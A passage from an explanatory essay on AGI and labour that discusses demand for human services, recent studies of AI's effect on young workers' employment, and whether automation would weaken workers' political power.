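A preference for human teachers or musicians could both protect wages and slow measured growth. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas predicts that workers will move into a "relational sector", where people pay partly for the human provider, much as 40% of American workers once moved off farms.

Philip Trammell shows how powerful even a mild preference of this kind could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers who get satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

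satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth, workers receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. When K is 10, people have so many machine-made goods that they would rather have a concert ticket than twice as many of those goods.

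Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen, because the formula assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers, but people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time, so even a free concert might lose its audience to better entertainment made by machines.

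There is some evidence for both views. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households devote a larger share of their spending to labour-intensive goods and services. But as Trammell points out, labour's share of American income has fallen even as the country has grown richer, a fall that Hubmer attributes to technology. In an exchange published by Imas, Trammell also objects to using today's billionaires to predict how everyone will spend when they are rich, since someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends today.

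Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output, and about half of that goes to wages. The sector would have to grow enormously to employ most people, and a few stars might earn much of the money.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Today's labour market shows little of what these models predict, except perhaps among young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

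Other studies from the same year found no general effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out chatbots having an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived, and that the change began before ChatGPT. These findings can all be true, since young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

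The gap among young workers may have another cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The Stanford group compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of general cutbacks but doesn't rule out that companies had hired too many junior programmers in particular. All three studies predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

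### Power without work

Industrial employers needed workers, who could stop production by striking. Governments needed them too, as taxpayers and soldiers. Some writers on AI argue that this dependence helped workers win the vote, unions and public services, and that AGI would end the dependence. A government with automated factories and an automated army could ignore a general strike and wouldn't have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

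British history supports only part of this argument. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports in 1814–1816, so the country already depended heavily on its cotton workers when the authorities attacked the crowd at Peterloo. Dependence alone didn't give workers rights, and they had to organise for decades to get them.

Oil-rich states may be better evidence, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing people's earnings. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that such states tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data from as far back as 1800, found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a publicly owned fund.

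Voters could do something similar with AGI by taxing its owners or giving every citizen shares. In the example with 100 workers, machines earn $495 million a year. If the workers shared a tenth of that equally, each would receive $495,000, almost ten times the wage. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working, because they still vote and politicians want their support.

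This reply assumes that elections and courts would keep working when the owners of machines had nearly all the income. Korinek says in Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026) that if the benefits went to five people, the technology would make no difference to the average person. Five people that rich could also spend heavily on politics to prevent the benefits from being shared. Laws that spread ownership would therefore be easier to pass while employers and governments still needed workers. Even then, a national fund would do little for people in countries that own few of the machines, because they can't vote on another country's taxes.
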